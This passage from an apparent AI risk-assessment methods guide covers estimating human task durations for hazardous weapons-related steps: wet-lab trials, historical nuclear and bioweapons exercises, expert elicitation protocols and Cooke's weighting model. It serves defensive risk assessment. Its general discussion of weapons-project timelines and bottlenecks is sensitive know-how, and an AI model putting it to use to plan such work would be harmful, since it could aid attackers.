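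Only two of the tasks have a median time, because fewer than half of the participants succeeded at each of the others. The whole core sequence takes a novice like these participants more than 156 hours in the laboratory. The trial provides no upper limit, and very little evidence about how long someone with five years' experience would take.

The 45-day median for growing cells is elapsed time and covers about 130 hours of scheduled sessions. Participants also worked on other tasks during those sessions, and cells take days to grow however skilled the person is. Hong and colleagues treat these times as a sign of how efficiently people got through the whole workflow, rather than of their speed on one task. An assessor who entered 45 days, or even 130 hours, as the human duration of growing cells would overstate it.

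Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates on the core sequence of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A survey of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. The sequence proved harder than either group expected, even though the organisers had run pilot tests. But many more people managed to grow cells without AI than the organisers had anticipated. The experts' errors therefore differed between tasks in the same laboratory, and applying a single correction to every step would have made some predictions worse.

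Participants didn't have to buy supplies or set up a laboratory. They did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and the DNA task was simpler than the real equivalent. These differences would make a complete project take longer than the trial suggests. But some of the trial's rules slowed participants down. Participants couldn't study between sessions or ask anyone for help, they couldn't start virus production until they had succeeded at growing cells, and the RNA task opened only at session 23.

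### Two government exercises

Governments have occasionally run larger exercises that come closer to a whole weapons project. In the Nth Country Experiment, Livermore Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, tested whether a few physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, the experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The remaining pair finished their final draft in December 1966 and presented the design for a hypothetical test in April 1967. The laboratory concluded that the weapon, which was never built, would have worked.

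The records give the project's duration as about three years and the labor as "three man years." Two or three people working full-time from spring 1964 to the end of 1966 would have put in more than five person-years, so both figures can be right only if the physicists spent roughly half their time on the project. That fits a State Department description of them as working part-time. At METR's 167 hours a month, three person-years is about 6,000 hours.

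The organisers expected the experiment to last one year because the physicists had one-year appointments. There is no sign that anyone worked out how long the design should take, so the threefold overrun is little evidence of how well experts estimate durations.

This design exercise differed from a real programme in several ways. The physicists were in the top quartile of US physics PhDs, according to the laboratory veteran who edited the project's report, and they could use the laboratory's computers. They chose a more difficult type of design partly because it interested them more, and acknowledged that they could have finished another type much sooner. Two reviewers pointed out that a government might care more about quick results. The 6,000 hours therefore measure the work of a talented team that did not take the shortest route, and they exclude all the work of obtaining materials and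 building a device.

Project BACHUS covered some of the practical work that the Nth Country Experiment left out. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran BACHUS in 1999 and 2000 to see whether a small team could set up a facility for producing biological agents with commercially available equipment, and whether anyone would notice. According to public accounts, the team got the facility working and produced harmless simulants without its purchases alerting the authorities. This is useful evidence about the set-up stage, which Hong and colleagues excluded. Converting the project's calendar dates into working hours would require records of how many people worked on it and for how long. The team also had government funding and didn't risk prison.

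### Why the real task may be slower or faster

Secrecy can add time to almost every part of a hazardous project. People who fear detection may split up their purchases, avoid asking obvious questions or stop for weeks after a scare. If a supplier refuses an order, they have to find another supplier or another approach. Some of the added time is work and some is only waiting, and the question sheet records the two separately.

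Poor feedback can cause longer delays. In the wet-lab trial, participants could send DNA samples away and get results within 24 hours. A clandestine group might have no safe way to run an equivalent check and could spend weeks building on a mistake. The Nth Country physicists had a milder version of this problem. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed whether an idea was right. The physicists did not learn whether their design would work until after their final briefing at the laboratory.

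Another possible delay comes from *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and personal contact and can't fully put into writing. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued for its importance in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons design, which the National Security Archive calls the classic exposition. On this view, designers depend on judgment they develop by working under experienced colleagues, so a new group couldn't repeat the work quickly even with a complete set of documents. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She attributes much of the slow progress in past programmes to how they were organised, including secrecy that kept specialists from learning from one another. If she is right, the delays from secrecy and tacit knowledge make each other worse, and an assessor who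 treats them as unrelated will underestimate their combined effect.

The exercises offer mixed support for the tacit-knowledge argument. Three physicists with no experience of weapons design produced a credible design from published sources, which suggests that design needs less personal instruction than one might think. But they never had to make anything, and practical skill should matter most in manufacturing. In the wet-lab trial, more than half of the novices managed to grow cells, the task they were expected to struggle to learn without a mentor. They did far worse at assembling DNA, where choosing the right components was a large part of the difficulty. Both groups in the trial said YouTube was their most helpful resource, so video may convey some of the skills that written instructions leave out.

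A real group can also be faster than people in an exercise. It can hire a specialist, work twelve-hour days, skip the paperwork and pick the easiest route to its goal. The assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a stand-in task always gives too short a time.

Suppose skilled people take a median of 12 hours on a stand-in that matches a laboratory step reasonably well. The assessor records each remaining difference between the stand-in and the step as a multiplier on working time. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic. The last row uses the earlier AI system with a four-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 1.

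| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower feedback after a failed attempt | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Precautions against detection | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Exercise rules that slowed people down | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| All three multiplied together | 0.7 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Estimated duration of the step (hours) | 8 | 19 | 72 |
| AI system's predicted chance | 32% | 17% | 5% |

The high column assumes that every difference is at its worst at the same time. That makes the range too wide if the differences are unrelated, but it may be realistic if one cause, such as extreme secrecy, drives several of them. Some delays are closer to a fixed number of hours than to a multiple of the task's length. METR's contractors, for example, lost an hour or more on each small repair. The assessor should add those hours separately instead of including them in a multiplier.

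Timing more people on the stand-in task would make the 12-hour figure more precise, but it would not narrow the ranges of the multipliers. The assessor needs to question people who know both kinds of work to narrow those.

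## Asking experts for a duration

An assessor can ask experts for a duration when no stand-in task closely resembles the hazardous step, or when she has timed a stand-in and needs to adjust the result. *Structured expert judgment* is a documented procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' numerical estimates and the uncertainty in them. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) advises using it only when other data are inadequate and there is little chance of getting more. The laboratory step in the last example meets that condition, since the assessor's own guesses for its duration range from 8 to 72 hours.

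### Choosing and briefing the panel

Hanea and colleagues put the practical size of a panel at four to ten people. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can shift the average a lot, and beyond about twelve, each extra person adds very little. It makes sense to recruit a few more people than the assessor needs, because some will drop out.

Choosing experts by reputation works badly. Studies that Hanea and colleagues cite found no correlation between an expert's credentials, or colleagues' recommendations, and the quality of the expert's judgments about uncertain facts. Hanea and colleagues recommend choosing a varied group instead. For the laboratory step, the assessor might look for someone who uses the technique every day, someone who teaches it, and someone who is called in when it fails. The teacher may be the most useful because she has watched many newcomers struggle, while a practitioner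 mostly remembers how long the work takes now that she is good at it.

Some experts have a stake in the answer. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a guide for healthcare decisions, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) warn that this can distort judgments even without a formal conflict of interest. Someone whose funding depends on a threat looking serious may lean towards short durations. If the assessor records these interests in advance, she can at least check whether the experts' estimates differ according to them.

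At least one specialist should help write the questions but not answer them. The panel also needs a briefing. SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds quantitative models of AI risk, gives its experts background data, forecasting advice and practice questions (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). Hanea and colleagues found no formal study showing that training improves the answers in this kind of procedure, though practice seems sensible. They cite 20 questions as a reasonable day's work. An assessor who wants two durations for each of twelve steps, one for a person working the step out and one for a person following instructions, already has 24 questions.

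### Four numbers from each expert

Each expert answers alone before hearing from anyone else. In the IDEA protocol (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), the expert gives four numbers for each quantity. Here the quantity is the number of working hours by which half of the 100 people described on the question sheet would have finished:

1. the lowest plausible number of hours
2. the highest plausible number of hours
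3. the best guess
4. how confident the expert is, as a percentage, that the true number lies between the lowest and the highest

Asking for the shortest and longest times first makes the expert think about how the step could go unusually well or badly before settling on a figure. Experts choose their own level of confidence because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked for a set level, such as a 90% interval.

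When experts are asked for the "lowest" and "highest" duration, they can easily take this to mean either their uncertainty about the median time or the variation between people. If an expert is certain that half of the group would finish within 10 hours, her range should be 10 to 10. But if she thinks about individual people, and they vary as much as METR's baseliners did, she will say something like 4 to 27 hours, because about 80% of them would finish between those times. Murray and colleagues specify that the range should express the expert's uncertainty rather than natural variation. The assessor should say this in the question, and get the variation between people from the counts on the question sheet.

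Experts who choose different confidence levels give ranges that the assessor can't compare directly. Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 30 hours, and she is 60% confident that it takes between 10 and 90. A simple way to turn this into a 90% range is to increase the distance from her best guess to each end by half. This gives 0 to 120 hours, but no step takes zero hours. Doing the same on a logarithmic scale gives 6 to 156 hours, and fitting a log-normal curve to her answers gives 3.5 to 257. Because the methods give such different ranges, the assessor should show the expert the converted range and ask whether she accepts it.

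The question sheet uses a different format, in which the assessor supplies the hours and the expert estimates how many people would finish in that time. Soares and colleagues call this a fixed-interval method and suggest it may be more intuitive for experts with little statistical training. Using both formats lets the assessor check whether an expert's answers are consistent. If her best guess is 30 hours but she also thinks that 70 of the 100 people would finish within 20, she has misunderstood one of the questions or needs to think again.

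### Discussion, revision and consensus

Suppose six experts give these invented best guesses for the step, then discuss them and answer again in private.

| Expert | Private guess (hours) | What the discussion brought out | Revised guess (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Had assumed that the person had written instructions | 25 |
| B | 16 | | 20 |
| C | 20 | | 24 |
| D | 30 | | 30 |
| E | 40 | | 36 |
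| F | 200 | Had counted 160 hours of waiting | 40 |

The geometric mean falls only from 30 hours to 28, but the highest guess goes from 20 times the lowest to twice the lowest. A and F had good reason to change their guesses, because they had been answering a different question. B, C and E may have learned something from the others' reasons, or may just have felt more comfortable near the middle. The assessor can't tell which from the numbers alone, so she needs the reasons in writing.

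Three widely used procedures start with private estimates but differ in what follows. In the Delphi method, experts never talk to each other. A coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers, usually with reasons, and each expert revises alone, often several times. In IDEA, a facilitator leads a discussion of the anonymous first answers, and each expert then gives a second private estimate. The Sheffield framework, SHELF, also includes a discussion, but the group then agrees on a single probability distribution.

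| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous summaries only | Facilitated discussion | Facilitated discussion, preferably in person |
| Answers after feedback | Private, over several rounds | Private, one more round | One answer from the group |
| Final result | An average, or agreement after enough rounds | An average | The group's agreed distribution |
| Main protection | Against deference to senior or forceful people | Against misread questions and pressure to agree | Against misread questions and gaps in any one person's knowledge |
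| Main weakness | Experts can't question each other | Experts influence each other | Agreement can hide real uncertainty |

In SHELF, experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the whole discussion. In *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides*, a European food-safety assessment, the facilitator asked the seven experts for this judgement rather than an average or a compromise. The observer could remain very unsure, so a group can agree on a wide range. A facilitator can also watch for false agreement. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery, the facilitator kept an average of the individual answers hidden from the group, as a benchmark in case the discussion narrowed the range without good reason.

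Soares and colleagues think seeking consensus may make the final range too narrow, but they see a place for SHELF where little is known and experts can fill gaps in each other's knowledge. Delphi has a related problem when researchers continue until the panel agrees, because studies have defined consensus as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. A version from the European Food Safety Authority avoids this by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the answers from the last one.

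The evidence doesn't settle which procedure is best. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA by randomly dividing 76 people into eight groups and asking them to predict 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef that could later be checked. Pooled answers were nearly always better than individual ones, and discussion improved them further. For SHELF, Hanea and colleagues cite a single validation study, with three experts, in which the group's answer was better than any expert's first answer. They know of no large experiment comparing the procedures.

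IDEA's second private round lets the assessor see whether experts still disagree about a duration, which a single agreed figure could hide. If two experts think a hazardous step takes four hours and two think it takes forty, an AI system with a four-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 1 would have an even chance of completing it by the first estimate and about a 9% chance by the second. But IDEA also requires experts to explain their reasons to each other, which is awkward when the reasons are sensitive. For the most dangerous steps, the assessor can use written Delphi rounds instead and remove sensitive details before anyone else reads them.

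### SaferAI's studies of cyberattacks

The closest published example in AI risk is SaferAI's 2025 work, which used the IDEA protocol. It mainly estimated risk parameters, such as the chance that an attack succeeds, the number of attackers and the damage they do. Durations were mostly an input to these estimates. Experts judged what an attacker could do with an AI system able to solve competition challenges with a given first-solve time.

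SaferAI began with a two-hour online pilot, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The organisers told the experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of successfully creating and deploying a piece of malware without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance with help from AI systems that could solve increasingly hard challenges, with first-solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. They spent fifteen minutes on each challenge: seven and a half reading and answering privately, five discussing, and two and a half revising their answers.

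Eleven of the twenty people invited accepted, and seven answered every question. The organisers later removed answers from two of the seven, who had misunderstood the question. One expert's answer for the easiest challenge fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which seems to have exposed a misunderstanding.

The experts worked in two groups, and their published answers show how quickly a group can come to agree. On the easiest challenge, the four members of one group began between 27% and 35% and ended between 28% and 29%. On the fourth challenge, three of them began between 40% and 60% and ended between 55% and 60%. But the two groups moved towards different views. One thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system that could solve hard challenges would help them a lot. The other thought that competition challenges are too tidy to show much about real malware, and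 gave lower figures. An organiser who had run only one of these groups could have wrongly taken its agreement as evidence that its estimates were accurate. An assessor with enough experts should therefore run two groups and compare their answers.

Participants also asked how long the attackers had to complete the step, as the scenario included no time limit. An expert who assumed a weekend and one who assumed six months could reasonably have given very different probabilities.

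Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, with ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability for each. Each round had 50 questions with four numbers each, or 200 numbers in total, plus written reasons. SaferAI reduced the work by skipping any factor whose probability was already at least 85% without AI. The experts answered in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then answered again. One such model can take up to a month of part-time work.

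The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. A duration has no upper limit either, so an assessor should expect experts to disagree widely about how many hours a task takes.

One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline the organisers had supplied, and seems to have ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Both answers are possible, but an assessor would want to know whether the experts meant them. She can compare each answer with the figures in the briefing while the expert is still available, and ask for a reason where they conflict. She shouldn't correct the answer herself, because the expert may think the baseline is wrong.

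Murray and colleagues also looked at whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as people might if they knew they were outliers. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts barely widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. This analysis only compares experts with the group's average, which could itself be wrong.

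### How the wording changes the answer

A number mentioned before a question can pull the answer towards it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Magne Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg (2004) found this in estimates of software work. People told that a customer expected a small job gave much lower estimates than those told that the customer expected a large one, even though the experimenters had said that the customer's expectation was no guide to the real effort.

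A timed result from a stand-in is good evidence, but it can also anchor the experts' estimates. The assessor can ask for private estimates first and reveal the result before the discussion, so that the record shows how far it moved people. The order of questions can have a similar effect. In SaferAI's pilot, the challenges became steadily harder, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their answer each time. Giving each expert the steps in a different random order would spread that effect out.

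Estimates also depend on whether the question fixes the task or the time. The title of a paper by Torleif Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Karl Halvor Teigen (2011) describes a reader who needs five minutes to read two pages but expects to read four if given five minutes, which halves the implied time per page. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik had already found that people gave lower estimates of effort for software work when asked how much they could complete in a given time than when asked how long a given task would take.

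The question sheet also fixes the time, so it may have this problem. Participants in those experiments estimated an amount of work rather than a number of people, so the effect may be smaller here or absent. The assessor can check by giving half the panel the counts first and the other half the four-number question first.

Breaking a task into parts tends to lengthen the estimate. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) asked some people to list the parts of a task, such as holiday shopping or formatting a document, before predicting how long it would take. They predicted longer times than people who made no list, especially for tasks with many parts. Listing the parts reminds people of work they would otherwise forget. It can also lead to double counting, for instance if two experts each include the time spent checking a result that passes from one step to the next. Jørgensen (2004) recommended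 adding up the parts unless the estimator has experience of a very similar project. Few people have that experience with hazardous work, so estimates from parts are usually the better starting point.

### Asking without handing over a plan

Very few people have done the hazardous work, and secrecy laws may stop them from discussing it. If an organisation with secret records agrees to release a range of hours, the assessor can't examine the reasoning behind it, so she should report it separately from the panel's answers.

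Most of the panel will therefore be specialists in one technique. They know how long their part takes when it goes well, but may never have seen what happens before or after it. Their estimates miss work between steps, such as when a product is good enough for one specialist's purposes but useless for the next. The assessor can ask a few people who have managed long projects to estimate the whole task independently. If the steps add up to 160 hours and the project managers say 500, then probably either the step estimates omit repeated work and handovers or the managers have included waiting time.

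Specialists don't need the whole plan to judge a step. A small core team with the right clearance can keep the plan and write a sheet for each step that covers only the following:

- the general skills that the step needs, and at what level
- how soon the person would know whether an attempt had worked
- how often trained people fail at comparable harmless work
- the kind of facility and equipment available
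- what would count as finished, in general terms

The sheet leaves out the material, the method, the purpose and the step's place in the sequence. Each specialist sees only the steps she needs to judge. The experts keep their written reasons to the same level of detail. A comment such as "Most people would need three or four attempts" is useful to the other experts, but an explanation of how to avoid the failures could help an attacker. A member of the core team reads every comment before passing it on and attends any discussion.

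Vaguer descriptions leave more room for experts to imagine different tasks, and SaferAI's participants found many ambiguities even in a fairly specific scenario. The assessor can measure how much this affects the estimates by using a harmless step, giving half the panel a full description and the other half a version with the details removed. If the second group's answers are three times as spread out, missing details are probably widening the ranges for the hazardous steps too.

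The final report can describe how the assessor chose the panel, the general wording of the questions, the spread of the answers and the duration of a broad stage of the work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop of 22 experts favoured *tiered disclosure*, in which the public gets the main findings and trusted technical bodies get the details. Participants thought the structure of a risk model would often be more useful to share than its individual numbers, which may be more sensitive. For a weapons project, the structure could be just as sensitive, because the order of the steps is part of the plan. A list of the slow steps could also help an attacker, so the safest figure to publish is a range for several steps combined. In a small field, a list of the panel's job titles could identify its members, so the assessor should publish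 only what they have agreed to share about themselves.

### Doubts about expertise in biology

Jackson and colleagues also report that few people know both a dangerous field and AI, and that the workshop's participants considered both kinds of knowledge necessary for meaningful estimates of AI risk. They discussed using professional forecasters, or AI models acting as experts, as partial substitutes, but had doubts about each.

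The shortage of experts is less severe for durations. SaferAI's experts had to work out what an AI system's success on a competition challenge would mean for a criminal. An expert estimating how long a step takes a person without AI help needs to know only the work itself. The assessor makes the comparison with AI afterwards.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) raises a deeper objection about biological weapons. Experts on cyberattacks can start from breach reports and databases of known weaknesses, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record. Experts therefore have to imagine how a hypothetical person would perform a task that nobody has been seen to attempt, and later events may never show whether they were right. The paper argues that structured questioning can make these opinions more precise and expose disagreements, but can't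 turn them into measurements. Small panels and restricted information add to the problem.

Asking experts about hypothetical attackers is already an established method in biosecurity. Anterola and colleagues name RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific among the organisations that use some form of it. They find no published study that covers every stage, gives an estimate for each one, starts from an explicit baseline and is accepted across AI companies. They recommend panels that mix biosecurity researchers, biological weapons experts and people who work on defences, all trained in how to express uncertainty.

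Their objection is strongest for the frequency of attacks and the number of casualties, where there is hardly anything to observe. Many of the activities in a biological project also occur in ordinary laboratories, where researchers can record whether people finish and how long they take, then compare the results with predictions. In the wet-lab trial, for example, fewer novices completed the core tasks than specialists and superforecasters had expected. Nobody can check predictions about the hazardous step this way, but an assessor can test how well each member of her panel predicts the most similar harmless work.

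## Scoring experts on known durations and combining their answers

The best-known way to run such a test is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988. Each expert answers *seed questions* before answering questions about the hazardous steps. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or will learn them later, but the experts don't. The organisers score each expert on the seed questions and give experts with better scores more weight in the combined estimate.

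For each question, every expert gives three *quantiles*, at 5%, 50% and 95%. If an expert gives 10 hours as her 5% quantile, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true duration is below 10 hours. An assessor who used the four-number format has to convert the answers to these quantiles first.

### Calibration

The three quantiles divide the possible durations into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of the true durations will fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 95% quantile, and 5% above it. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures how far the observed shares depart from these:

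$$I(s;p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}, \qquad C = P\big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s;p)\big)$$

Here:

- $s_k$ is the share of true durations that fell in bin $k$.
- $p_k$ is the expected share: 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.
- $N$ is the number of seeds.
- $I(s;p)$ is the *relative information*, which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.
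- $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. With enough independent seeds, $2N\,I$ roughly follows this distribution if the expert's probabilities are right.
- $C$ is the calibration score, between 0 and 1.

Suppose an assessor uses ten timed harmless tasks as seeds, and two experts get these invented results.

| Where the timed duration fell | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
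|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Between the 5% quantile and the median | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Between the median and the 95% quantile | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $2N\,I$ | | 1.50 | 19.1 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.0003 |

For A, the relative information is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.05)$, or about 0.075, and multiplying by 20 gives 1.50. If A's probabilities were right, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large 68% of the time. The same probability for B is about 0.03%. Nine of the ten tasks took longer than B's median, and five took longer than B's 95% quantile, so B's estimates are too short. The model reduces B's weight but doesn't lengthen B's estimates, which would be a separate correction.

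Experts can also score lower for ranges that are too wide. An expert whose ranges contained all ten seed durations, with five on each side of her medians, would score 0.55. The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, for an expert with one duration below her range, one above it and four in each of the middle bins.

### Information, weight and cut-off

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The information score is

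$$\text{Inf} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the share of the whole range for seed $i$ that the expert's bin $k$ takes up. That range covers every expert's quantiles and the true duration, and analysts usually extend it by 10% at each end. They can measure it on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale suits durations, which tend to differ by multiples.

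Suppose one seed took 14 hours. A's quantiles were 4, 10 and 30 hours, and B's were 3, 5 and 9. Together, these values span 3 to 30 hours, or 2.4 to 38 after the extension. A's information score on this seed is 0.10 and B's is 0.59, because B's range was much narrower. The true duration barely affects this score, so B scores higher even though 14 hours was outside B's range.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that her calibration reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

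$$w = C \times \text{Inf} \ \text{ if } C \ge \alpha, \qquad w = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

If the other nine seeds gave the same information scores, A's weight would be about 0.07 and B's about 0.0002. B's information score is six times A's, but A's calibration score is more than 2,000 times B's. Without a cut-off, A would get 99.8% of the total weight.

Cooke proved that experts do best in the long run by reporting what they really believe. The proof requires a cut-off but doesn't specify its value. Analysts usually treat the combined estimate as one more expert and choose the cut-off that gives it the best score on the seeds. They can also calculate a separate weight for each expert on each question, using the expert's information score on that question alone. An expert who knows little about a step can then reduce her influence on it by giving a wider range.

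The formula treats the seeds as independent. An expert who learned that she had missed the first four would probably widen her later ranges, so the assessor should not reveal any of the true durations until the questioning is over.

### Combining two answers for step X

Suppose A and B now estimate the duration of a hazardous step. The last column uses the earlier AI system with a four-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 1, and takes the median as the human duration.

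| | 5% quantile (hours) | Median (hours) | 95% quantile (hours) | AI system's predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 40 | 160 | 9% |
| Expert B | 4 | 8 | 16 | 33% |
| Equal weights, averaging distributions | 4 | 14 | 141 | 23% |
| Equal weights, averaging quantiles | 7 | 24 | 88 | 14% |
| Performance weights | 10 | 40 | 160 | 9% |

To average the distributions, the assessor takes each possible number of hours and averages the two experts' probabilities that the step takes no longer than that. For 16 hours, A's probability is about 20% and B's is 95%, which gives 58%. To average the quantiles, she takes the mean of the two 5% quantiles, then of the two medians, and so on. In the last row, any cut-off between 0.0003 and 0.68 excludes B, so both methods give A's answer.

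Averaging distributions preserves the experts' disagreement. The top of the combined range is 33 times the bottom, compared with 16 times for A and 4 times for B. Averaging quantiles gives a ratio of 13. With this method, the ratio always lies between the two experts' own ratios, even if their ranges don't overlap, so two confident experts who contradict each other would produce a narrow combined range. Averaging the logarithms of the quantiles, which may seem natural for durations, gives an even narrower range here, from 6 to 51 hours.

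Averaging quantiles performed poorly in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) review in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, though people often use it because it's easy, and some defend it. In 18 of the studies, the averaged quantiles missed the true answers badly enough for a statistical test to reject them at the 5% level. An assessor who gives her experts equal weights should therefore average their distributions instead. Murray and colleagues do something similar in SaferAI's risk models, where they fit a distribution to each expert's answers and pool random samples from those distributions.

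### How well the weights work on new questions

The 33 studies date from 2006 to March 2015 and had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each. Colson and Cooke scored each kind of weighting by multiplying the calibration and information scores of its combined estimate. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in all but one study, but on the same seeds that had determined the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that tests of this kind don't show whether the weights help on other questions, and that they score the weights with the same formula that produced them.

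Robert Clemen had raised the first of these problems in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked how well the combined estimate predicted its answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five.

Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weights, using coin tosses as an example. One expert thinks the chance of heads is 80%, and another thinks it is 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weights, so the combined chance of heads is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined chance of tails drops to 32%, and the analyst uses this figure to predict the removed tail. The example is extreme, but it shows that removing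 an answer shifts weight towards the experts who predicted it worst.

Justin Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) instead divided each study's seeds in every possible way into a training set, which determined the weights, and a test set. Colson and Cooke corrected small errors in Eggstaff's code and applied it to their own 33 studies. They prefer to count only the divisions with about 80% of the seeds in the training set, because weights based on a few seeds are unstable.

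| Test | Studies | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one seed removed at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all divisions | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, all divisions | 33 | 23 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of seeds for training | 33 | 26 |
| Eggstaff's and Colson and Cooke's studies without overlaps, all divisions | 73 | 54 |

If the two kinds of weighting were equally good, a result like 26 out of 33 would occur about one time in a thousand. However, when Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended their analysis from 28 older studies to 40, they no longer found a significant advantage for performance weights. Colson and Cooke point out that Lin and Cheng's figures differ from the published results of the same studies. Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome, but independent researchers wrote the original code for the largest test.

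The advantage of performance weights is also smaller on new questions. The average ratio of their combined score to that of equal weights fell from 3.4 on the original seeds to 1.4 on the test seeds, and the advantage came from narrower ranges. With 80% of the seeds used for training, performance weights had twice the information of equal weights but only about three-quarters of the calibration score. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, since calibration scores commonly differ between experts by factors of thousands. But the lower calibration score is a reason to prefer equal weights if an assessor's main worry is a range that is too narrow.

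Performance weights do better on a different measure, how close the median is to the true answer. Eggstaff and colleagues found that, across 75 million predictions, the performance-weighted median was closer than the equal-weighted one 74% of the time. Those predictions reuse the same few dozen studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. But the measure doesn't depend on the width of the ranges, so narrower ranges can't explain the result.

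The choice of cut-off may matter more than the choice between performance weights and equal weights. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seeds and measured the error on new questions with a score that Cooke's model doesn't use. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. When Calleo chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the seeds, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and most or all of the gain disappeared. The experts were simulated, but real panels carry the same risk of fitting a rule too closely to 20 seeds. An assessor can avoid this by fixing a low cut-off in advance.

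Equal weighting is a better fallback than the experts' individual scores suggest. Fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, yet the equal-weighted combination had a calibration score above 0.05 in 32 of the 33. Averaging the distributions of experts who disagree produces a wide range, which offsets much of their individual overconfidence.

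### From harmless tasks to hazardous ones

All of these tests use some seeds to predict others. Researchers can seldom check the quantities they wanted to estimate, and an assessor cannot check the duration of a hazardous step. She has to take her seeds from harmless tasks or past events, and assume that someone who predicts those durations well will also predict the hazardous one well.

In one of the 33 studies, which was in a similar position, 12 experts estimated how people would respond to different doses of biological agents that terrorists might use, and were scored on 12 seeds. When 80% of the seeds were used for training, performance weights scored twice as high as equal weights on the rest. This suggests that the experts were consistent, but the test used only seeds, and their performance on questions about the agents could be different. In a study of surgical procedures, performance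 weights did worse than equal weights however the seeds were divided.

Some of what the seeds measure probably carries over to hazardous tasks. An expert whose ranges are much too narrow on ten harmless tasks will probably also give ranges that are too narrow for a task involving a weapon. Knowledge of the work is more specific to each field. In an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than its students on technical questions, in both calibration and information. That supports taking seeds from the expert's own field, but it also means that a good score in one field may be a poor guide to performance in another. When Eggstaff and colleagues divided some large studies into parts, the results sometimes differed widely between parts, even with the same experts.

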